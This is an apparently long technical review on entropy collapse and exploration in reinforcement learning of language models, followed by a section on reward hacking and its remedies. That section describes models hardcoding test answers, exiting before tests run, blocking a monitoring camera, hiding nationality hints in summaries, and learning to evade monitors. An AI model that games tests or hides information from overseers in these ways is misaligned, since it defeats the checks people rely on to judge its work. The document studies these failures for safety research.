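With GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. At a position with an entropy of 1 nat, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.4 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.6. Where the model was uncertain, training therefore reinforces successful choices more strongly and punishes failed ones less. The cap keeps a penalty from turning into a reward.

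In *Reasoning with Exploration*, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. After GRPO training it solved 14, and with the extra term it solved 17. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the term lowered the score on the same test from 25 to 24. The term also does not directly reward a spread-out policy, since reinforcing a likely token at an uncertain position makes that position less uncertain. Hao and colleagues found that giving high-entropy tokens larger advantages can speed up collapse once entropy has begun to fall.

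### Moving the reference model

A KL penalty keeps a model near its reference policy but also limits how much it can learn. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. ProRL, Nvidia's recipe for long training runs, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent copy of the model being trained.

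The formula for the best policy shows what these resets do. If every stage of training reached its optimum, each would multiply an answer's probability by exp(r/β), apart from the constant that makes probabilities sum to 1. After n stages, the result would be

πₙ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

Five stages with a β of 0.01 therefore have the same optimum as one stage with a β of 0.002. Each reset loosens the overall penalty while limiting how far the model moves within a stage. In principle, equally rewarded answers keep their original probability ratio throughout.

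Sampling can make a correct answer rare by chance. The old reference model would push that answer's probability back up, but a reset makes the new, lower probability the reference. Resets help a model keep learning, but they do not bring back solutions it has already lost. ProRL's results cannot isolate the effect of resets because its recipe makes other changes too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, credits a higher upper clipping limit, one of the techniques it borrowed, with helping to retain entropy.

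### A higher ceiling for rare tokens

The clipping in PPO and GRPO restricts increases in probability most for rare tokens. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

DAPO raises the upper ε from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch. If the token reached its limit with every batch, it would climb to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO keeps the lower ε at 0.2, because raising it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

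In *DAPO*, raising the upper clipping limit increased the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 from 36 to 38 per cent. The full recipe raised it from 30 to 50. The largest single gain, from 42 to 50, came from dynamic sampling, which replaces questions that give GRPO no training signal because the model's answers are all right or all wrong. The researchers added the parts one after another, so the gain from each might depend on the order.

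The higher limit adds almost no computation, but Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *STARE* that tokens seldom reach it when developers update the model only once with each batch. With several updates per batch, entropy can instead rise too far, because nothing in the rule stops it.

### When rounding decides the outcome

Numerical precision can determine whether the higher limit works. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that common training software rounds the logarithms of token probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16. Near a probability of 0.01, the rounded logarithm can change only in steps of about 0.03, so the measured ratio between new and old probabilities can be wrong by up to 3 per cent. Near 0.9, the steps are about 0.0005.

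Petrenko and colleagues prove that such rounding makes the measured ratio too high on average, so rewarded tokens reach the upper limit early and punished tokens reach the lower limit late. Both effects work against DAPO's change. For a token with probability 0.01, their formula gives an average bias below 0.01 per cent, which seems too small to explain much by itself. But when they removed the rounding and trained in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on one task went from collapsing to rising rapidly, even though the rounding had changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1 per cent of tokens.

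Some reported collapses may therefore have come from the software rather than the algorithm. Lower numerical precision can also make entropy surge instead of collapse. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO. Using 8-bit numbers for both training and sampling made entropy prone to surges and cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.9 to 35.7 per cent. Recalibrating the clipping limits raised accuracy to 47.9 per cent.

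### Sparing a handful of tokens

Cui and colleagues traced much of the fall in entropy to a tiny share of tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage. They proposed two ways of restraining them. Clip-Cov computes each token's contribution,

(log π − average log π) × (A − average A)

and removes a few high-scoring tokens from the update, choosing them at random from within a set range. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training agents, the share is 0.0002, or about 50 tokens in a batch of 250,000. KL-Cov leaves such tokens in the update but penalises any change in the policy there. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies that penalty to the top 0.02 per cent.

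verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of that training library, gives average scores for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model of 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with the higher clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. The gain over GRPO at 7 billion parameters was only 2.0 points.

A token can have high covariance because it is common and appeared in a correct answer, or because it is rare and appeared in a wrong one. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that the top 1 per cent of tokens supplied 92 per cent of the positive covariance in wrong answers, but only 10 per cent in correct ones. Clip-Cov may therefore often work by protecting rare tokens in wrong answers. Some of these tokens begin useful methods that the model has not yet mastered, and others are mistakes.

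Clip-Cov has also proved hard to keep stable. In *What Broke & Why*, entropy settled into a slow decline from 0.73 to 0.64, which helped accuracy on simple questions. But the run described earlier, in which accuracy on MATH500 fell almost to zero, also used Clip-Cov. Once nearly every answer failed, Clip-Cov had almost nothing to act on.

### Feedback that holds entropy near a target

A controller can measure entropy during training and adjust the updates in response. Petrenko and colleagues developed two such methods. REPO changes each token's advantage according to how likely the token was. One version of it is mathematically the same as an entropy bonus, but needs only the sampled token's probability and not the scores of the whole vocabulary, which take up a lot of memory. The version they tested, REPO-R, uses

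A′ = A − ζ|A| log π

With a ζ of 0.05, the largest value allowed, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.23 for a token with probability 0.01 and +1.005 for a token with probability 0.9. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.77 for the first token and −0.995 for the second. The controller doubles ζ when entropy falls below its starting value and halves it when entropy rises above. If entropy stays too high, ζ becomes negative and the effect reverses.

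Their other method, ADAPO, raises DAPO's upper clipping limit by 5 per cent when entropy is too low and lowers it by 5 per cent when entropy is too high, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32.

Petrenko and colleagues tested these methods on AIME and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over three runs, along with the change in entropy from the start of training to the best checkpoint. RLOO is a simple algorithm that updates the model once per batch.

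| Method | AppWorld success | Entropy change | AIME 2024 accuracy | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77% | −36% | 53% | +28% |
| GRPO | 67% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 71% | +27% | not tested | not tested |
| REPO-R | 73% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| ADAPO | 78% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| DAPO | 73% | +298% | 43% | +519% |

On AppWorld, every method that kept more entropy than GRPO also beat it, but on AIME, accuracy was lower the more entropy rose. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily on such problems, which would leave little to discover by exploring. They also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and a model that explores more may reach that limit before it finishes. RLOO did as well as ADAPO on AppWorld and better on AIME, so its single update per batch may be the simplest remedy. This approach is slower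 on large systems because training has to wait for new answers before each update.

Keeping entropy may matter more when a model has another task to learn. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy has almost no gradient to learn from. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AIME and then AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. The models trained with GRPO did much worse on the second task than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R. GRPO had also done worse on AppWorld when that was the first task, so lost entropy may not account for the whole difference. Training all the models on the second task with the same algorithm would separate the effect of lost entropy from that of the algorithm used on the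 second task.

### Balancing each batch

Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates how each token's update will change entropy. Let I be the total of the increases in a batch and D the total of the decreases. OPEFO multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5.

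On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.5 per cent with GRPO and 52.4 with OPEFO. But OPEFO updates the model once per batch, while the GRPO run updated it eight times. GRPO with one update per batch reached 50.1, so two-thirds of the gain came from updating less often. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates.

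The average λ during training was only about 0.001. Luo and colleagues likewise prove, for long answers and large batches, that a slight change in the weight of rare tokens is enough to reverse the direction in which entropy changes. Their method, STARE, gives more weight to the least likely tokens in correct answers whenever entropy is below a target. A second version also reduces the penalties on the least likely tokens in wrong answers. They report accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 between 4 and 8 per cent above DAPO and other methods, and training that stayed stable for more than 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models. If such small changes can make entropy rise instead of collapse, it is not surprising that so many remedies raise it, but raising it in the right places is harder.

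### Planning the whole curve

Chen and colleagues vary the clipping limits during training so that entropy rises and then falls, or oscillates as it declines. Entrocraft, the method in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), follows a planned curve more directly by setting a target range for entropy. It drops all answers with a positive advantage from the update when entropy is below the range, so the model learns only from its failures, and drops the failures when entropy is above it.

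Training with a fixed entropy target of 0.5 worked at first but became unstable after 200,000 samples. By then the model was usually right, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few wrong answers. Lowering the target linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 kept training stable and gave the best results. After 400,000 samples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 16.2 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 9.4 per cent for GRPO and 15.0 per cent for Clip-Cov.

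Li and colleagues write in their introduction that Entrocraft raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 by 50 per cent, but in their main comparison it rose from 40.0 to 46.7 per cent, or from 12 problems to 14. The method also has a drawback that does not show up in entropy measurements. When entropy is low, Entrocraft discards correct answers however rare they are. If one attempt in eight finds the only workable method for a hard problem, the update penalises the seven failures but does not reinforce the success.

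### Rewarding coverage and rarity

Some researchers train directly on pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, raising p slightly increases pass@k by that amount times

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 8, this factor is about 5.6 when p is 0.05, 0.06 when p is 0.5, and less than one millionth when p is 0.9. In ordinary training, the factor is 1 in all three cases. Training on pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems the model seldom solves, and easy problems are less likely to displace the rare solutions to hard ones.

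Training on pass@k slows gains in accuracy on problems the model already solves about half the time. It also does not reward variety itself, since one reliable method scores as well as five. If none of the model's samples solves a problem, the model still has no success to learn from.

A rarity bonus assigns more reward to correct answers that the model was unlikely to give. Petrenko and colleagues mention a method that sets the bonus by ranking the answers in a batch by probability. Hao and colleagues explain that the bonus raises entropy because it strengthens the updates that make rare correct choices more likely and weakens those that reinforce common ones.

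Training leaves the ratio between two answers' probabilities unchanged if probability times advantage is the same for both. To keep that ratio constant, a bonus would therefore have to give a correct answer at 1 per cent probability 15 times the advantage of one at 15 per cent. A bonus that large would also reinforce odd phrasing and lucky guesses, since these can make an answer rare, as a clever step can.

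Bonuses can also reward new outcomes whether or not they are correct. A standard bonus is c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has reached that outcome and c sets the size of the bonus. This suits a game in which a new room may lead to further progress, but it is less suited to a competition problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because a model that had already tried the right answer could earn the bonus 999 more times by trying the others. Schmied and colleagues' bonus for untried buttons worked well partly because the model had to try a button to learn its reward.

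*FlowRL* (2025) trains the model to match a distribution in which better answers are more likely but all good answers keep some probability, instead of training it to maximise reward. If two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and the target is proportional to reward, the model should give them in a ratio of 10 to 9, whereas a pure maximiser would eventually give only the first. *FlowRL* reports average gains in mathematics of 10.0 per cent over GRPO and 5.1 per cent over PPO.

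Matching requires an estimate of the constant that makes the target probabilities sum to 1, which differs for every question. FlowRL trains an extra network to estimate it. *GFlowRL* (2026) found that this network becomes unstable alongside very large models, and estimates the constant from the group of sampled answers instead. Another difficulty is that the target assigns probability to whole answers, not methods. If one proof has a million acceptable wordings and another has ten, a target that treats all correct answers equally gives nearly all the probability to the first proof.

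### Hotter sampling and search

Sampling at temperature T divides all the scores by T before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely. If training uses the same temperature, raising it only delays collapse. The earlier agent with two actions needed 540 steps to go from even odds to a 0.99 preference. At a temperature of 2, the gap between the scores has to grow twice as large for the same preference, and each update moves it half as far. Assuming exact gradients, the agent needs four times as many steps, or 2,160, but ends up just as certain. This fits what Yue and colleagues found after training, when a higher temperature restored a model's entropy but not its lost solutions.

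Search changes which situations the agent explores from. Go-Explore keeps an archive of promising states in a game, returns to one of them, and only then tries new actions, so the agent can go back to areas it has only partly explored. Returning is easy with a language model, because the system can save the first part of an answer and let the model continue from there. Suppose a proof needs two unlikely steps, each with a 1 per cent chance. Starting afresh every time takes 10,000 attempts on average. Saving the first step when it appears reduces this to about 200 shorter attempts. However, it can be hard to recognise that the first step is worth saving, especially in an essay, where progress is harder to judge than in a game or with a proof checker.

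*ENVS* (2026) applies search to agents that operate computer screens, then trains a model to imitate the verified results. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture of actions in the data. If the search found that a menu and a keyboard shortcut both work, and the data contain each half the time, training doesn't push the model to drop either. On 54 unfamiliar screens, this agent's choices had more entropy than the base model's, while a reinforcement-trained agent's had less. The method needs an environment that can check results, and any gap in what the search found carries over to the model.

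### Useful alternatives or noise?

Xu and colleagues compared several of these remedies on two base models, and Li and colleagues compared an overlapping set on one. For one base model from each study, the table gives the average percentage accuracy on a single attempt, then the average pass@32, also as a percentage. Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and pass@32 over four of those six. Li and colleagues used three benchmarks for both measures.

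| Method | Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 / 71.1 | 47.2 / 74.0 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 / 72.7 | not tested |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 / 66.6 | 47.0 / 71.9 |
| Higher clipping limit | 49.8 / 70.7 | 47.4 / 75.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 / 72.4 | 48.2 / 71.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 / 72.4 | not tested |
| OPEFO | 52.4 / 73.9 | not tested |
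| Entrocraft | not tested | 53.5 / 78.2 |

The plain entropy bonus lowered pass@32 in both studies, so the entropy it added seems to have been mostly noise. The higher clipping limit and Clip-Cov each helped coverage in one study and hurt it in the other. OPEFO and Entrocraft improved both accuracy and coverage, but each came first in a comparison run by its own inventors, and neither study tested the other's method. Li and colleagues left out ADAPO because they considered it a method for tool-using models, although Petrenko and colleagues had also tested it on mathematics. *FlowRL* and *STARE* report gains from separate experiments, so their percentages are not comparable with the other methods' results.

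Counting solution methods is a more direct test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared the algorithms on the same two Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GRPO kept 94 per cent of the smaller model's effective number of correct methods and 90 per cent of the larger model's. DAPO kept slightly fewer, 91 and 89 per cent, despite its higher clipping limit. KL-Cov kept 95 and 92 per cent, and Clip-Cov kept 96 and 94 per cent, though the 94 per cent was measured before the larger model's run failed.

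EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to the model's uncertainty and adds a signal about the reasoning itself, kept the most, at 99.9 and 96 per cent. On MATH500, the larger model trained with it matched the base model's pass@64 of 94.8 per cent and raised accuracy from 36.0 to 73.2 per cent. But the smaller model averaged slightly below its base model across five benchmarks, so it may have kept its old methods partly by learning less. With only one run of each algorithm at each size, differences of a point or two could be chance.

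## What reduces fixation on a reward proxy?

Better exploration helps an agent find whatever earns reward, including exploits. If a model skips a failing test once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, a skip appears in about one group in 125. If an exploration bonus makes skipping ten times as common, a skip appears in about one group in 13, and training starts to reinforce it much sooner. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that when a reward doesn't match the designers' intentions, the policies with the highest return tend to be undesirable, especially as exploration and optimisation improve. Exploration helps an agent that has missed a better behaviour, but an agent fixated on a proxy may already have found the behaviour that earns the most reward.

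### Repairing the grader

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the exploit. Hidden tests can do this when a program recognises a visible test and returns the expected answer, because the program will probably fail a test the model has never seen. However, hidden tests do not stop every hack. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with loopholes. The model could write the expected answers into its program or make the program exit before any test ran. Hidden tests would catch the first hack but not the second, because an early exit would skip them too. As a control, Jose and Stastny closed all the loopholes, and the resulting models did not hack.

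When developers cannot close a loophole, they can use a monitor to look for hacks. In the earlier example of skipped tests, honest work passed 10 per cent of the time and a hack always passed. If the monitor only cancels the reward for the hacks it catches, hacking earns more reward on average than honest work until the monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks. If the monitor also deducts a point for each hack it catches, that threshold falls to 45 per cent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties and other remedies on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reports that the best of them matched the performance of training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking, though results varied between runs.

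Repair lowers performance only slightly if honest work can still earn the reward, but someone has to notice the exploit first. Penalties may also teach a model to evade the monitor, a risk METR described.

### Rewards that run out

The boat in CoastRunners could circle profitably forever because the hundredth hit on a target was worth as much as the first. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which reward is the reduction in an agent's distance from a set point, such as a healthy blood sugar level. If D(h) is the drive, which grows as the level h moves away from the set point, a step from h to h′ earns

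r = D(h) − D(h′)

Suppose the set point is 10, the agent starts at 4, each helping of food adds 3, and the drive is the squared distance from the set point. The drive falls from 36 to 9 with the first helping and to 0 with the second, then rises to 9 with the third, so the rewards are 27, 9 and −9. The second helping is worth less than the first because the distance is squared. With the plain distance, the rewards would be 3, 3 and −3.

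Such an agent gains nothing by making itself hungry in order to eat again, because falling from 10 to 4 costs 36, exactly what the next two helpings return. With a discount factor γ, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The best policy therefore reduces the drive quickly and keeps it low. (Potential-based shaping would discount D(h′) as well, leaving only D₀ and no preference between policies.)

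A set point limits how much of something an agent pursues, but it doesn't ensure that the agent pursues the right thing. If skipped tests count as passed, an agent with a set point of ten passed tests could skip ten tests and stop. The designer also has to choose the level well, because an agent whose set point is too low stops when more would still be useful.

### A limit on paperclips

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how often an agent repeats an action. The proposal draws on opponent-process theory, in which a pleasant reaction is followed by a weaker but longer unpleasant one. When someone repeats the action quickly, the unpleasant reactions build up.

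Their example is an agent that makes paperclips for an office that needs about one an hour. With their default settings, making f paperclips a minute has a long-run value of

x²/(1 + x²) − 3y²/(K² + y²), where x = f/0.02 and y = f/0.004

The first term is the pleasant reaction and the second is the unpleasant one, which weakens as K increases. With a K of 12.4, the value peaks at 0.11 when the agent makes a paperclip every 67 minutes, falls to zero at one every 40 minutes, and reaches −0.65 at one every 20. The paper gives K as 9.2 for this case, but the formula reproduces the paper's results only with 12.4, the value given for another case. In that other case, the office needs a batch of five paperclips, the value peaks at five, and the limit is 12.

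Henry and colleagues simulated these equations without training an agent on them, and they chose K to put the peak where they wanted it. The simulations therefore show that the equations can express a limit, but they don't show that a learning agent would stay within it. Henry and colleagues also suggest using the model as a wrapper that regulates a system's outputs, which could stop an agent from acting on a fixation without removing the fixation.

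If the model supplied the reward instead, an agent that heavily discounted the future might still make too many paperclips, because the pleasant reaction comes first. People can similarly become addicted to a drug despite withdrawal.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the real goal in ordinary circumstances. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from simulated traffic with a few automated cars. When cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys. But the automated cars, when trained to maximise average speed, blocked the ramps onto a highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps did not move at all.

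Laidlaw and colleagues penalise an agent for spending time in states that a trusted policy rarely visits. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions the two policies would take in each state, but small differences in action can add up and lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin let glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

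They measure departure from the trusted policy with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)²/μ₀(s,a) − 1

Here μ(s,a) is the share of time the new policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ₀(s,a) is the same share for the trusted policy. Suppose the new policy spends half its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends one thousandth of its time, and otherwise behaves like the trusted policy. Then χ² is about 249, while the KL divergence is only 2.8.

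Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty can protect the true reward. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. If training raises the proxy by P standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(P − √((1 − c²)χ²))/c

standard deviations. With a c of 0.8, a P of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the guaranteed gain is 0.375. If more training raises P to 2 but χ² to 16, the lower bound becomes −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

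The table gives the true reward in four simulations; higher is better. The pandemic proxy left out the political downside of restrictions. In the tomato garden, the proxy also rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant appear watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
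| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on states and actions did better than the KL penalty in all four environments. However, the table uses the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward, and a developer with only a proxy could not measure true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty achieved only about 11 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, compared with 86 per cent in the insulin simulation. The χ² penalty also requires a second network to estimate how far the agent has moved from the reference policy.

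For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, so the difference matters mainly for agents that act over many steps. Either penalty can prevent a fixation only if the trusted policy does not already have it. Otherwise, the penalty helps preserve the fixation.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, to preserve how the model represents the task while leaving its answers unconstrained. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent in ordinary training, with equal or better accuracy. If this holds on other tasks, the method would avoid many of the drawbacks of keeping the agent's behaviour close to a trusted policy.

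### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps, none of which earns much by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the early steps because of the rewards that follow. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead gives each step only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the step looks for the future without seeing what it leads to.

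In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole by first pushing one in front of the camera. If this takes ten extra steps, it raises the total reward by 0.9, so ordinary training favours it. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera earns −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, and an overseer who wants only one box in the hole has no reason to approve it.

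Farquhar and colleagues also trained a Gemini model to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too simple, then code that did badly on better tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. Models trained by either method tried the exploit, so MONA's success did not depend on the model failing to find it.

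In a third test, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. In the simulated data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

The overseer's approval gives a step credit for later rewards. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, this kind of credit trapped the agent because it could collect the credit repeatedly by staying in the intermediate state. An agent trained with MONA does not plan to collect future approval, so it moves on to the goal if the overseer rates moving above staying.

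MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. It can also fail if the overseer bases approval on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden hints returned. MONA also reduces performance, because the agent cannot learn good plans whose value the overseer does not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems. Their experiments test whether MONA prevents exploits from forming, but not whether it removes existing ones.

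### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting still rewards the exploit but is meant to change what the model learns from it. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that the exploit is allowed, or even ask for it, and they remove this text before using the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate programs that passed a visible test without solving the problem. Adding an instruction to the training prompts that asked for such programs reduced hacking after training. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

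Instructing a model to produce an unwanted behaviour during training may protect against that behaviour because it leaves less for training to change. In imitation learning, an example raises the score of a response in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.99 for a hack with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 if an instruction first raises the probability to 0.9. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to protect better against it. However, in a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in one instruction made it much less effective.

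Jose and Stastny tested inoculation with reinforcement learning. Without it, their Llama models learned to hack in nearly every attempt and also behaved worse on unrelated tests, such as one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague. Models trained with inoculation still hacked, but they scored very similarly on other misbehaviour to models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in an earlier replication with different models.

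The exploit may become tied to the inoculating text. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time when their prompts included this text, and almost never once the researchers removed it. Similar text in a later prompt might bring the exploit back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it, so tests that use only ordinary prompts could miss it.

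Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then expressed approval of hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, they misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated approval of an exploit was therefore a poor predictor of how learning the exploit would affect it.

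Inoculation had little effect on performance when Wichers and colleagues applied it to examples without the unwanted behaviour, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions. Inoculation can also make a model learn to hack the reward sooner during reinforcement learning.

### Removing a fixation that has already formed

None of these experiments included the stricter devaluation test proposed earlier, which continues training a hacking model after its exploit has become worthless. Repairing the grader at that stage might change little, because GRPO updates a model only when rewards within a group differ. Jose and Stastny note that their models stopped updating once nearly every attempt was a successful hack. If a repair then makes every hack fail, the rewards are still equal because they are all zero.

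Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts are honest and one in ten of these succeeds. After the repair, only about 0.8 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the developer also deducts a point for each hack, even a failed honest attempt scores higher than the hacks in its group, and 7.7 per cent of groups contain at least one honest attempt.

The exploration that helps a model discover an exploit could also help it stop using that exploit. A developer could sample at a higher temperature or add honest solutions from a teacher. To test whether a fixation remained, researchers could train the hacking model and a copy saved before it learned to hack, using the same honest solutions and repaired grader for both. If both learned to solve the problems but only the hacking model kept returning to the exploit after it stopped earning reward, a lack of good examples could not explain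 the difference.
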